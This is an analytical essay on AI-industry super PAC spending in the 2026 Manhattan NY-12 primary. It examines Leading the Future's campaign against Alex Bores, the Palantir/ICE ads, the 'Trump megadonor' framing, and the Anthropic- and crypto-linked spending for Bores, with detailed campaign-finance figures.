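Popular Information came closest to arguing that the network was working for Trump. When it wrote in December 2025, Leading the Future had just released its first two television ads, one promoting Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, and the other attacking Bores. Popular Information concluded that the group was attacking Democrats and promoting Republicans, "exactly how Trump and his allies want it to operate". It suggested that the reason was Trump's leverage over the industry, which badly wanted the order on state laws that he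 had promised but not yet signed.

Two ads are a small sample, and Popular Information made its argument conditional on the pattern continuing. It continued only in part. By July 2026, just after the Manhattan primary, the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. The rival network, which Anthropic mainly funds, was more lopsided, with about three quarters of the money it spent supporting candidates going to Democrats.

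Leading the Future also backed Democrats who supported regulating AI. In May it endorsed Representatives Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted that all three had said AI needs regulating, for reasons that included privacy, jobs and the environment. The super PAC's two leaders also come from opposite parties, but this is weaker evidence because consultants work for whoever hires them.

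Two facts in the spending record support the critics' case. First, the network leaned further towards Republicans after the primaries. According to Citation Needed, its support for Republicans grew by $9.5 million between July and November, while its support for Democrats grew by $3.1 million. Second, it spent nothing against Republicans, although some of them also want stricter AI rules and the rival network was spending money to help them. A group that cared only about AI policy might have been expected to oppose at least one of them.

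The Manhattan race is a poor example of spending for Trump's benefit. The district would elect a Democrat regardless, so defeating Bores could not give Trump another vote in the House. Micah Lasher, who won, had also supported the RAISE Act.

The content of the ads also fits badly with the theory. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission promoted Gober in Texas as a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". In Manhattan, Think Big accused Bores of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" through his work at Palantir. An organisation devoted to Trump's agenda would be unlikely to pay for ads that present helping with his deportations as a disgrace, but one devoted to AI policy might if its consultants thought the message would work in that district.

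Ryan Cooper (2026) predicted this sort of advertising in *Tracking the Flood of AI Political Spending*. AI is unpopular, Cooper wrote in The American Prospect, so its super PACs avoid the subject and run "pretextual ads" about something else. Maio says much the same and claims that the ads against Bores never mention the RAISE Act. This is true of the Palantir ads but misleading about the whole campaign. According to Popular Information, the first ad was about AI regulation and accused Bores of giving "dysfunctional bureaucrats" power over the technology. The campaign switched to Palantir and ICE afterwards.

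In October 2025 an anonymous source, whom NBC News described as familiar with Trump's thinking, called the AI industry's support for the super PAC "a slap in the face". The source complained that AI companies were paying a former aide to Chuck Schumer to elect Democrats, but may have been exaggerating to frighten donors. Popular Information read the remark as a warning that "appears to be working". The super PAC's later endorsements of Democrats suggest that the warning was less effective than the newsletter thought.

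Later events make the friction more believable. At the end of March 2026, Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff who had founded MAGA Inc., emerged as the head of a new group, Innovation Council Action. One of its directors, Charles Gantt, was also MAGA Inc.'s treasurer. The group claimed to have $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda, and David Sacks, a Trump adviser, publicly welcomed it. Transformer reported that many saw it as the answer to the White House's problem with Leading the Future. Almost three months later, Transformer could find no election spending by the group, and a video the group had posted on YouTube had 15 views.

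If Leading the Future had been doing what Trump's circle wanted, there would have been little need for a second group. But the dispute was about electing Democrats, not about what AI law should say. The president and the donors agreed throughout on preempting state AI laws. The claim that the ads advanced Trump's AI policy is therefore fairly well supported, provided it refers only to this shared goal.

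Most of the better-informed critics focused on the AI industry's political influence rather than its donors' support for Trump. In June Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, launched AI Money Watch, a website that uses FEC filings to show where Leading the Future spends its money. The announcement, *New Website Tracks AI Dark Money Campaign Spending* (2026), mentions Trump only for pushing to ban state AI laws and omits the gift to MAGA Inc. Brendan Fischer of Campaign Legal Center, quoted in Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, said in the first weeks of the campaign against Bores that megadonors were pressing politicians "in both parties" to follow the industry. The centre's September report also says the industry backs sympathetic candidates "regardless of political affiliation". It counts Anthropic among the companies and people who gave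 more than $180 million to influence the midterms, which would make little sense if the complaint were about Trump.

Even Maio, one of the network's most hostile critics, writes that its strategy "is not partisan in any conventional sense". Molly White suggested another commercial motive, telling NPR that the fight "mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Michigan Public.

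### An endorsement of Bores's own law

In June, Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act, the law for which it had apparently been punishing Bores. At about the same time, Build American AI, part of the same network, endorsed SB 315, an AI safety bill in Illinois. None of these commentators had predicted the endorsements. Only months earlier, the two groups had run a $10 million campaign against such state laws.

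The change is hard to reconcile with the claim that the group takes its direction from Trump, whose executive order targeted state AI laws. It also went against the known position of the network's largest donors. Transformer reported that another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both the RAISE Act and SB 315. The firm has long argued against a "patchwork" of state rules.

The new position was much closer to OpenAI's. The company had dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability and had endorsed SB 315 instead. Lehane was promoting what he called "reverse federalism", in which laws such as New York's would set the standard for a federal one. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly afterwards, once it had passed. This is probably the best circumstantial evidence that OpenAI's views influenced the network. But it rests only on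 timing, and the group could have decided for itself to stop opposing a bill that had already passed.

What the endorsement implies about the campaign against Bores depends on which version of the RAISE Act is meant. In November 2025, the network attacked him over the stronger bill that the legislature had passed. By June 2026, the milder final version had replaced it. The network could accept the weaker law without conceding that it had been wrong to oppose the stronger bill, and could still want to keep Bores out of Congress, where he hoped to go further.

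Even so, the endorsement makes the network's original complaint seem weak. Almost half of the spending against Bores appeared in reports filed after June 4, around the time his opponents were endorsing his law. If they could accept the law, they must have had some other reason to spend another $4 million against its author.

Deterrence is the obvious possible motive. *The Influence Machine*, another newsletter post from May, had argued that the point was to "make an example" of Bores. It cited an analysis on the web forum LessWrong, in which people working on AI policy in Washington said that members of Congress were already receiving advice to avoid taking positions in favour of AI safety. These people are anonymous, and the newsletter reports their claims second-hand. But deterrence would explain why a group might keep attacking a politician after accepting the law he wrote. This explanation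 also doesn't depend on the donation to Trump, which *The Influence Machine* never mentions.

The network had publicly promised to spend up to $10 million against Bores, and it may have kept spending simply because stopping in the last three weeks would have looked like a defeat.

### Whether Democrats should discount the ads

The final claim, about what Democrats should do, appeared most plainly in a letter that was not about Bores, The Tech Oversight Project's *COALITION LETTER* (2026). In the letter, dated April 15, the group and 13 other organisations asked Democratic members of Congress whom Leading the Future had endorsed to disavow the support because it came from "Donald Trump’s biggest backers". They also warned against rules written by "Trump cronies".

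The letter also gives reasons unrelated to the donors' identity. It objects to preemption and says the network's agenda would undo state laws protecting children and workers. A Democrat could agree with both points without knowing who had given to MAGA Inc. The references to Trump make the request more urgent but add no further objection to the policy.

Leading the Future treated its endorsements of Democrats as proof that it was not partisan, but in its letter the coalition described the same endorsements as a way of "undermining Democrats". When money for Republicans counts as helping Trump and money for Democrats counts as infiltration, no pattern of spending could answer the charge. The critics would need to say what a group of AI investors that was not working for Trump would have done differently.

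Orlins made the more modest suggestion that readers who saw the ads should "ask who paid for them, and what that person wants". This is sensible advice, because most voters cannot investigate the claims in a thirty-second ad, and knowing who paid for it helps them decide how much checking it needs.

The advice is even more reasonable because the network was not always open with left-leaning audiences. *The Influence Machine* reports that in April a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI, using a brief from Build American AI. The agency picked influencers with left-of-centre followers, and viewers would not have learned who was paying. The videos were meant for the kind of voter who lives in Bores's district, though they were not about him.

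The donation to Trump's super PAC is most relevant to the Palantir ads, which were meant to make Democrats angry that Bores had helped ICE. People who had given $25 million to support the president directing ICE's deportations were unlikely to share that anger, so voters had good reason to think the ads insincere. An interest in AI regulation would have been much weaker evidence of insincerity, since many people in the industry dislike Trump's immigration policy.

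An insincere ad can still be accurate. Bores did work at Palantir, and whether he left over its ICE contract, as he says, does not depend on who paid for the ads. Factual errors are a firmer reason to discount them, and Popular Information found one in the first ad, which said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, were backing Bores. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement concerned with AI safety, among other causes. Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest.

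## How Bores and allied groups used the donors as a campaign theme

Before Leading the Future ran any ads against him, Bores predicted that it would avoid AI. Polls showed broad support for safety rules, so he expected the group to pick an issue that made Manhattan Democrats angrier. According to Politico's *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), he was mostly right. Think Big began with an ad about the RAISE Act, then turned to accusing him of profiting from deportations. Bores replied by disputing the facts and talking about who had paid for the ads.

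### From the RAISE Act to ICE

The first ad ran in December 2025 and lasted 42 seconds. In it, Think Big argued that the RAISE Act "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules that would CRUSH innovation" and cost New York jobs. The ad showed a grim-looking Bores over the state capitol in Albany. It also showed a New York Times story about a fundraiser Bores had co-hosted for Governor Hochul, which supporters of effective altruism had attended, and then Sam Bankman-Fried in an orange jumpsuit. Josh Vlasto told Politico that he thought he had put Bankman-Fried in the jumpsuit himself. He wanted to present Bores as an "outlier" from the world of "doomers", a dismissive word for people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe.

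Six weeks later, on a Friday in late January, Think Big released a 30-second ad about Palantir. Its case against Bores began with the line "He made hundreds of thousands of dollars building and selling the tech for ICE." CNN's David Wright described the Palantir advertising in February in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. As Bores's LinkedIn page appeared on screen, a narrator said he was "running from his past, while ICE is in our communities" and added, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech. Manhattan is smarter than that."

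Think Big brought up Palantir several times. A social media spot in early February highlighted donations to Bores from Palantir employees. In May, an ad questioned why he had really left Palantir, according to Politico's *AI spending reshapes race to replace Jerry Nadler* (2026). By the first televised debate, on June 4, Think Big was also running an ad that called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests.

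ICE raids were leading the news in January, and federal agents had killed two people in Minneapolis. Vlasto openly explained the shift to ICE, telling Politico that a link to the agency was "going to be a potent issue" in a Democratic primary and that his group would run whatever campaign was "most effective". He did not claim that the network objected to Palantir's work for ICE.

Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group partly funded by AI sceptics, thought the order of the ads was deliberate. He said the first was meant to show other legislators that regulating AI would make them a target, and the second how unpleasant that could be. That is possible, but Vlasto's remarks support a simpler explanation, which is that deportation was a better subject than AI law for turning Manhattan Democrats against a candidate.

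### What Bores did at Palantir

The Palantir ads hurt Bores partly because he was among the most outspoken critics of ICE in the race. He wanted to abolish the agency and had called for Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem to be impeached. City & State's *Alex Bores' work at Palantir complicates his anti-ICE stance* (2026) reconstructed his time at the company and found the account mostly consistent, though it leaves some awkward questions.

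Bores joined Palantir in November 2014 and left in March 2019. By then he was one of a few people leading its work for the federal government. ICE was already a client when he arrived. He says he never worked on the ICE contract and that his projects were for other agencies, including the Department of Justice and Veterans Affairs. His campaign said a 2018 patent with his name on it covered a database system for reading big banks' loan records, and that the Justice Department used the system but ICE did not.

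The dates make Bores's account of leaving Palantir harder to assess. In 2022 he said he "quit when they made the decision to renew" the ICE contract without safeguards he had recommended. But Palantir renewed it in August 2019, five months after he left. Alyssa Cass, his campaign spokeswoman, said he had expected the renewal. She said he made plans to leave once it became clear that Palantir would let ICE's deportation division use its software, not just the division that investigates trafficking. She also said he had turned down stock options and refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

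Bores had also lined up another job before quitting, at a company that made anti-money-laundering software for banks. This doesn't contradict Cass, since people who quit on principle still need to earn a living. The timing is harder to reconcile with Cass's account, because The Intercept had reported in 2017 that ICE's deportation arm was using Palantir's system, and Bores stayed for well over a year after that. He gave few details of how he had objected inside the company, beyond talking to colleagues, although Cass said Bores had refused a government request to add immigration work to a Justice Department contract.

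In February, Bloomberg Government's *NY Congressional Candidate Faced Palantir Sexual Comments Claim* (2026) complicated the question of why Bores left Palantir. It reported the claim in its headline, along with Bores's statement that he had quit over the ICE contract.

These reports show that Bores held a senior job at a company that built or sold products for ICE, but they don't show that he built or sold any himself. That is a weaker charge than the one in Think Big's ad. A fair ad could have said that he worked for an ICE contractor for more than four years and that his reason for leaving is hard to verify. Even that would have hurt him. Criticism also came from outside the super PAC. In January Kirsten John Foy, who runs the civil rights group Arc of Justice, objected to sending people to Washington whose careers were "deeply embedded in the very machinery" behind ICE. Foy did not answer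 when City & State asked whether he was working with a rival candidate or a PAC.

Two current and three former Palantir employees also criticized the ads, telling Fast Company that they considered the campaign opportunistic (*A Palantir cofounder is backing a group attacking Alex Bores*). Some thought it misrepresented Bores's record, and several saw it as more a dispute within the tech industry than an argument about immigration.

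### The cease-and-desist letter and the Palantir co-founder

Bores's campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter over the weekend after the ICE ad appeared. In the letter, the campaign called the ad's statements "false and defamatory" and said they hurt his professional standing as well as his campaign, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026). The campaign also wrote to the television stations. It accused Think Big of buying the airtime so late on Friday that stations could not pull the ad before Monday.

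Think Big did not back down. Vlasto called Bores a hypocrite and demanded that he disclose his products, clients and pay at Palantir. Lupe Todd-Medina, a Democratic strategist speaking generally, said campaigns send such letters when they think an attack has gone beyond the usual gamesmanship into "outright lying". The letter did at least get Bores's denial into stories about the ad.

Leading the Future had named Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, among its backers. On social media, Bores called it "ironic" that a Palantir billionaire was attacking him for having worked at Palantir, as Nguyen (2026) reported in The Verge's *AI tried to bury this politician*. He told CNN that he had given up "millions of dollars" by quitting, and that the group's backers had "profited off of" the ICE contract and were using the money to lie about him.

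Bores was right that Leading the Future had presented Lonsdale, a founder of Palantir, as a supporter while its affiliate treated a job there as a disgrace. But he had much less evidence that Palantir money had paid for the ads, because Lonsdale's $250,000 went to the network's Republican affiliate. CNN also corrected its story to clarify that Palantir's current executives were not among Leading the Future's donors.

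Another drawback of the Palantir connection was that Bores himself had taken money from the company's employees. He disclosed in October that they gave $15,200 on his first day of fundraising, a little over 1 percent of the total. A rank-and-file employee's donation is hardly comparable to a founder's support for a super PAC, but Think Big used the donations in its February ad.

The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future supported the "Trump megadonor" case better than Lonsdale's did, because it was a hundred times larger and had helped pay for the ads.

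### From thanking the super PAC to "Trump's megadonors"

Bores first responded to Leading the Future by thanking it. When the group named him as its target on November 17, 2025, he was at a workshop on AI and journalism in Washington. He said there that he appreciated how "straightforward" the group was about wanting to stop someone who might regulate big technology companies, and that "I just basically forward that to my constituents." The same month, he told WIRED that he wanted to thank the group "for their partnership in raising up the issue" of AI regulation. He later admitted that the news had rattled him at first.

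Those early remarks were about the industry's money and what it hoped to gain by spending it. In a January interview with NOTUS, Bores compared the network's $100 million to a venture capital investment. He said the donors wanted control over work, schools, utility bills and the climate, and that their "returns could be trillions". Much the same argument could apply to any industry that spends heavily on elections, and it did not depend on the donors having any connection to Trump.

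After MAGA Inc.'s filing showed that the Brockmans had given $25 million, Bores called Greg Brockman Trump's largest donor in a post on X. That is true only for the second half of 2025, and only if the couple's donations are counted together. In his January 26 statement on the ICE ad, Bores criticised the super PAC's links to Trump donors and called its backers "AI Goliaths" and "AI oligarchs". He described the district as "ground zero" for a movement against them.

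For months Bores spread this message without paying for advertising. His campaign told The Verge that it placed its first ad buy on May 11, 2026, nearly seven months after he entered the race and six weeks before the primary. Think Big had been on the air since December. Lis Smith, a Democratic operative who has worked on New York campaigns, called New York City the country's most expensive media market and said the attention was "a gift" to a candidate who had been little known outside political circles.

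Cass similarly told The Verge that the campaign had expected to work hard to make voters care about AI regulation, and then the super PAC "started doing that work for us". She had an interest in suggesting that an opponent was wasting its money, but the difficulty was real, since Bores was best known for a technical state law that few voters had any reason to follow.

By May the campaign was using the "Trump megadonor" charge. Vlasto had said that Bores owed his support to investments by Anthropic, its investors and the groups it funds. In a response published by Politico on May 19, Cass called Vlasto's organisation "the AI Super PAC run by Trump's megadonors" and joked that its AI models must be hallucinating again if it believed that teachers and union workers had been tricked into backing Bores.

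"Run by" was wrong, since Vlasto and Zac Moffatt run Leading the Future. Cass could have said "funded by" without weakening her point.

The campaign also challenged Leading the Future to a debate that month, to be held before June 23, and offered to let the super PAC choose the moderator and its own representative. Leading the Future declined to comment, and Nguyen (2026), in The Verge's *Anthropic and OpenAI take their beef to the midterm elections*, put the chances at "slim to none". A debate would have exposed Bores to questions about his own supporters as well, but issuing the challenge had little downside for him and let him treat the super PAC, rather than Lasher, as his real opponent. It also gave him another chance to name the donors. Nguyen quotes him calling the group "the Marc Andreessen-Greg Brockman-Joe Lonsdale-backed Leading the Future super PAC".

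At the televised debate on June 4, Lasher and Jack Schlossberg attacked Bores over his own backers in AI and cryptocurrency. Bores tried to make that criticism part of the theme. *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway’s ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated* (Izaguirre, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The Trump disinformation is coming from inside the party." After a commercial break, he contrasted himself with how the texts, mailers and television ads portrayed him. "But I am terrifying to Trump’s megadonors and apparently to my opponents as well," he added.

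Bores had some basis for saying that he frightened rich opponents of AI regulation, since they had committed millions of dollars to stopping him. He was less fair in calling his rivals' criticism "Trump disinformation," because Anthropic had given money to a group supporting him. City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026) reported that he also dismissed the criticism as MAGA talking points and argued that OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won.

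Shortly before the vote, Bores linked Trump to the policy itself, telling NOTUS in *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026) that he had passed his AI law "over the objection of Donald Trump’s executive order". This simplifies the timeline, since the legislature passed the bill six months before Trump signed the order and only Hochul's signature came after it. Still, it was true and relevant to voters that New York had adopted AI rules while the president was trying to stop states from doing so.

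Bores made the argument most fully in an essay in The Nation on June 16, a week before the primary. He recalled that Franklin Roosevelt said at Madison Square Garden in 1936 that his wealthy opponents were united in hating him and that he welcomed it. Bores called Leading the Future's spending "in its way, a credential" and wrote that Democrats should make the same argument as Roosevelt, because opposition from concentrated wealth shows that something important is at stake.

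The essay names Brockman, Lonsdale, Perplexity and Andreessen's firm but does not mention that any of them gave to Trump. It mentions Trump only as the head of an administration trying to reverse workers' gains. The phrase "tech billionaires" was apparently enough to make the case to readers of a left-wing magazine. This suggests that the donations to Trump were useful but not essential to Bores's broader argument against concentrated money.

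Bores also argued in the essay that if he lost, politicians everywhere would avoid AI, and that if he won, they would learn that a candidate could survive this kind of spending. He wrote that the super PAC's founders had publicly said they wanted to "make an example" of him, but he did not say who had used those words or where.

### Allied groups make the same case

The super PACs on Bores's side could not plan their ads with him, so they were responsible for their own wording, but they could read his public statements and his website. Politico reported that the site had a page of messaging instructions describing him as someone who had "stood up to powerful interests", a message the campaign wanted "especially Seniors, Women over the age of 55 and progressive voters" to see. Politico quoted nothing from the page about Trump or the donors.

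Some allies started naming the donors on November 17, the day Leading the Future chose Bores as its target. In a press release that day, the Tech Oversight Project (2025) identified Andreessen and Brockman as personal backers and said the super PAC had an "explicit goal of attacking Democrats" who wanted to hold technology companies to account. More than two months before Bores had to answer the ICE ad, the group was already presenting the dispute as one between Democrats and hostile billionaires, although the super PAC had promised to back candidates of either party.

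In February the Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic arm of Public First Action, made a similar argument in a video ad. "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat," the ad said. It named Bores as their target and called him the only one who had stood up to them. The PAC spent $450,000 to support Bores, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

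This wording was less precise than "Trump megadonors", since Greg Brockman and Ron Conway had both supported Democratic presidential candidates. Calling Bores the "only one" to stand up to the donors also left out Lasher, who had supported the RAISE Act.

In one ad in the series, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump’s megadonors designed to destroy Alex Bores". The ad ran during the commercial break on June 4, when three of the five commercials were about Bores, Izaguirre reported for the Associated Press. The first of the three was Think Big's "bought and sold" ad, and the remaining one presented Bores as a champion of the working class.

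Izaguirre does not say who paid for the robotic-voice ad. It could have been Bores's campaign, which had been buying airtime since May 11, or one of several super PACs that were also advertising for him. The wording is close to Cass's statement from two weeks earlier, but a super PAC could have taken the phrase from Politico without speaking to anyone on the campaign, so the ad's words cannot safely be attributed to Bores.

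The scriptwriter avoided Cass's mistake by saying that megadonors "funded" the super PAC. "Designed to destroy Alex Bores" was an exaggeration, because Leading the Future started two months before Bores entered the race. But the device was clever, because most viewers would have found it hard to picture a network of committees with dull names. The ad replaced the network with a single villain who explained in one sentence who had paid for it and why.

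The Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC, took up the theme on June 18, after early voting had begun. It spent $250,000 on two videos about the billionaires' efforts to stop Bores, according to Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*. In one, the group said that "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" were spending millions to buy the seat and urged voters to "send them a message". It was accurate to describe Brockman as "one of" Trump's biggest donors, though calling him "the largest" would have been doubtful.

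The group had registered in May and raised $5 million. Its funders included current and former technology workers, the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and the Working Families Party, a progressive party influential in New York. A companion nonprofit, Guardrails Action, was to lobby against the AI industry.

The nonprofit's first purchase was about 3 percent of what Think Big eventually spent against Bores. Adam Green, a board member, acknowledged that it could not match the industry's spending. He wanted to turn Leading the Future's "volume from an asset to a liability", so that each additional ad would remind voters who was paying. He cited Elon Musk's spending on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race as a precedent, saying it had motivated people to turn out and vote against Musk. A spokesperson said the alliance would follow Leading the Future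 into other races.

Green also explained why Bores needed another ally when groups with Anthropic's money had already spent more than $10 million on him. Anthropic "doesn’t have clean hands", he told Wimbish, so it could not easily tell voters to distrust ads paid for by big AI companies, but a group backed by teachers and other workers could. The new group was a more credible source for that message, but it had a small budget and only five days before the primary to reach voters.

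### How the theme worked

The theme gave Bores a short answer to a complicated accusation. To rebut the ICE ad on its merits, he had to explain which federal contracts he had worked on, which division of ICE used the software, and why he left before the renewal he objected to. Few voters would listen to all of that. He could say much more quickly that Trump's donors were paying for the ad, which gave Democrats a reason to distrust it without checking the details. But this answer did not address those details, since Brockman's donations have no bearing on when Palantir renewed its contract.

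Bores also used the attacks as evidence of his independence. Representative Pat Ryan, the first sitting member of New York's congressional delegation to endorse him, told Politico that if people "that rich and powerful are coming at him", then "he must be doing something right". By that reasoning, each new ad from Think Big strengthened the case for Bores. Chris Coffey, a strategist who supported Lasher, said he had sometimes wondered whether the anti-Bores group "was in cahoots with him".

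The connection to Trump mattered in a primary that City & State had expected to be mainly about how the candidates would fight the president's agenda. AI safety rules were an odd subject for that contest, but by identifying the rules' opponents as Trump's donors, Bores could present his specialty as another way of resisting Trump. Think Big had likewise tried to tie Bores to Trump's deportations through Palantir. Both sides were using Trump to make Manhattan Democrats care about a dispute that had begun over a state technology law.

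The link was partly about policy, since Trump and the donors both wanted to override state AI laws. But the slogan drew attention to the donors' personal association with Trump rather than this shared policy, and a voter could easily take it to mean that Trump or his political operation was attacking Bores. Nguyen went further, writing in The Verge that the billionaires targeting Bores were donating to Trump's White House ballroom "in exchange for AI deregulation". No published record shows such an exchange.

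Opposition to the donors also united people who disagreed on other issues. Our Revolution, a progressive group founded by Senator Bernie Sanders, supported Bores despite disagreeing with him about military funding for Israel. Its executive director, Joseph Geevarghese, admitted that Bores was probably not who came to mind as a "leftist progressive", but said his willingness to challenge corporate power set him apart. Cameron Kasky, a progressive who had left the race and endorsed nobody, told Politico that having "the evil AI overlords" as enemies probably helped Bores. He contrasted Bores with Lasher, whose outside support came from a super PAC backed by the billionaire Michael Bloomberg.

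Heavy spending by Brockman and Andreessen only partly supported the argument that Bores was independent. It is decent evidence that they did not expect him to do what they wanted, but no evidence that he was independent of other wealthy people in the industry, some of whom were paying to elect him. Vlasto said that Bores and his supporters became defensive about anything that "pierces the veneer that he is a victim". Schlossberg used the campaign's own phrase against it. In remarks that Newsday (2026) carried from the Associated Press, he said that Bores was in the middle of a "civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" and that it had "nothing to do with standing up to Trump’s mega donors".

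## The counter-charge that Bores had AI and crypto backers too

By primary day, super PACs with backers in AI and cryptocurrency had spent about $19.4 million to elect Bores, more than twice what Think Big spent to defeat him. Bores had asked voters to distrust ads that tech billionaires paid for, yet he got more help of that kind than any other candidate in the race.

Josh Vlasto made this case for Leading the Future in a statement that Brown and colleagues quoted a week before the vote. He said the group had warned "from day one" that Anthropic, its investors and "the dark-money groups it funds" would spend millions on Bores. Leading the Future also called Bores the only candidate who was "bought and paid for", a phrase similar to "bought and sold" in Think Big's ad.

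Two of Bores's rivals took up the argument at the June 4 debate. Lasher used the first 30 seconds of his first answer to say that he was the one candidate "not backed by any of the big AI companies", according to City & State. He accused Bores of telling only "half the story" by leaving out Anthropic and a "crypto billionaire" who was spending $3.5 million. Afterwards he told reporters that Bores was "perpetrating a fraud on the voters". (Lasher had a billionaire's help too, from Michael Bloomberg.)

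Lasher's $1 million figure for Anthropic was too low if he meant the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which had already spent about $3 million on Bores. By coincidence, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given $1 million to a related super PAC a month earlier, but the gift did not become public until July.

Izaguirre reported that Schlossberg said it mattered most "whether the regulators are disinterested", and that he called Bores's proposed AI rules "a dream come true" for tech companies because he thought the rules would give them too much control.

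### Where the money came from

Most of it came from the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent roughly $13.1 million on Bores. By the end of September 2026, the committee had raised $20.7 million for all its races, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). About three quarters of that came from its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, and another fifth came from a sister super PAC, Public First.

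Anthropic gave its $20 million to the nonprofit. When the company announced the gift in February, Bloomberg described it as campaign money in the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). But Anthropic (2026) wrote in July, when it gave a second $20 million, that both donations were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any election.

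If so, Anthropic's corporate money did not buy ads for Bores, and headlines about Anthropic spending $10 million to rescue him were wrong. But the restriction matters less than it might seem, because Public First Action pays for both education and elections, and a gift that covers education leaves more of its other donors' money for elections.

The nonprofit had raised more than $80 million by June 30, and a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had still given only its first $20 million, which would leave about $60 million from other donors (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the group, told the Associated Press that $30 million had come from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. He was arguing that the group was not an Anthropic tool, and the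 totals partly support him. They also mean that most of the donors behind the largest pro-Bores campaign are unknown.

Donations from Anthropic's employees are easier to trace. Public First's filing for April through June lists $3.4 million in donations, more than 90 percent of it from people who worked at Anthropic. Amodei's $1 million arrived on May 4. Four members of the company's technical staff gave about $2.15 million between June 8 and June 11, and on June 12 the super PAC sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy. Public First filed the report on July 15, three weeks after the vote. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) covered Amodei's gift the next day.

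Dream NYC, a smaller super PAC, backed only Bores. Daniel Ziegler, a machine learning researcher at Anthropic, gave it $290,000 by the end of March, according to Transformer's tracker, and another $500,000 in May. Together, these donations made up about two thirds of the $1.2 million it had raised by June 3. Dream NYC's filing also lists $200,000 from an OpenAI employee, which makes it harder to describe the race as Anthropic against OpenAI.

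Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple and an investor in Anthropic, supplied all but $1,500 of the $3.5 million that You Can Push Back had raised through May, according to the group's filing. By then the group had spent $1.9 million on independent expenditures, all before May, and another $1 million on consultants and other operating costs. Published totals of spending "for Bores" generally leave out operating costs, so they understate what Larsen paid.

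### How $450,000 became $19.4 million

The pro-Bores money started later than the money against him and then grew much faster.

| Date in 2026 | Reported spending for Bores | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 19 | $0.45 million | Jobs and Democracy's first purchase |
| March | $0.60 million | Groups favouring stronger AI safeguards |
| June 4 | $5.50 million | Jobs and Democracy, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC |
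| June 10 | about $6.7 million | The same three, added up from their latest filings |
| June 17 | over $10 million | Groups partly funded by Anthropic, without Larsen's |
| June 23 | $19.4 million | All the pro-Bores groups with tech donors |

The March figure, from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, was less than a third of what Think Big had spent by then. It fits the committees' first-quarter reports, which show nearly $470,000 from Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios, and about $118,000 from Dream NYC.

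The two sides were still almost level on June 10. Jobs and Democracy's report that day put its running total for Bores at $3.9 million. Adding the other two groups' last known totals gives about $6.7 million, against Think Big's $6.47 million. Nearly two thirds of the money for Bores therefore appeared in the last two weeks, while his opponents added less than $2 million.

On June 4, City & State counted more than $6.3 million of outside spending for Bores, while Transformer counted $5.5 million. Dream NYC accounts for about $340,000 of the gap, because its filing showed more spending than the tracker had recorded. Late filings may explain some of the rest. The FEC questioned Jobs and Democracy PAC about the timing of its 48-hour reports that spring, and the committee's treasurer said in its *Response to Request for Additional Information (RFAI)* (2026) that it had since tightened its procedures.

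The final figures vary mostly because reporters counted different committees:

- About $13 million is the Public First network alone. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives that figure, and Citation Needed's *Public First* has $13.2 million. Taking Think Big's $8.16 million from the $21.3 million that Sledge found for the two rival networks leaves $13.1 million.
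- About $19 million adds Larsen's group and Dream NYC. Nguyen, in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*, uses $19.4 million from Transformer, and AInauten's *The $27 million Al proxy war over Alex Bores* has $19.26 million.
- About $27 million, the number in several headlines, is both sides together.

Leading the Future gave a higher figure, telling The New Republic that Anthropic's allies had spent $21 million "across 5 dark-money super PACs". It did not name the five in that statement. The Guardrails Alliance may have been one of them, but its $250,000 would not account for the difference. "Dark-money" is a fair description of Jobs and Democracy but a poor one of Dream NYC and You Can Push Back, whose main donors are on record.

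The $19.4 million total still does not quite add up. If Jobs and Democracy spent $13.1 million, the other two groups must have spent $6.3 million. But by early June they had reported only $2.8 million in independent expenditures and had less than $700,000 left. Either they raised several million dollars in the last three weeks, from donors voters could not have looked up in time, or Transformer was already using a higher figure for Jobs and Democracy.

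The second explanation is plausible because the tracker showed $15.03 million for that committee by December. Part of the increase could be money that was later returned. According to the treasurer's letter, which doesn't give the amount, a digital ad purchase still appeared as spending after the vendor had refunded it. The total probably shouldn't be stated more precisely than "about $19 million."

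### The TikTok and Instagram accounts

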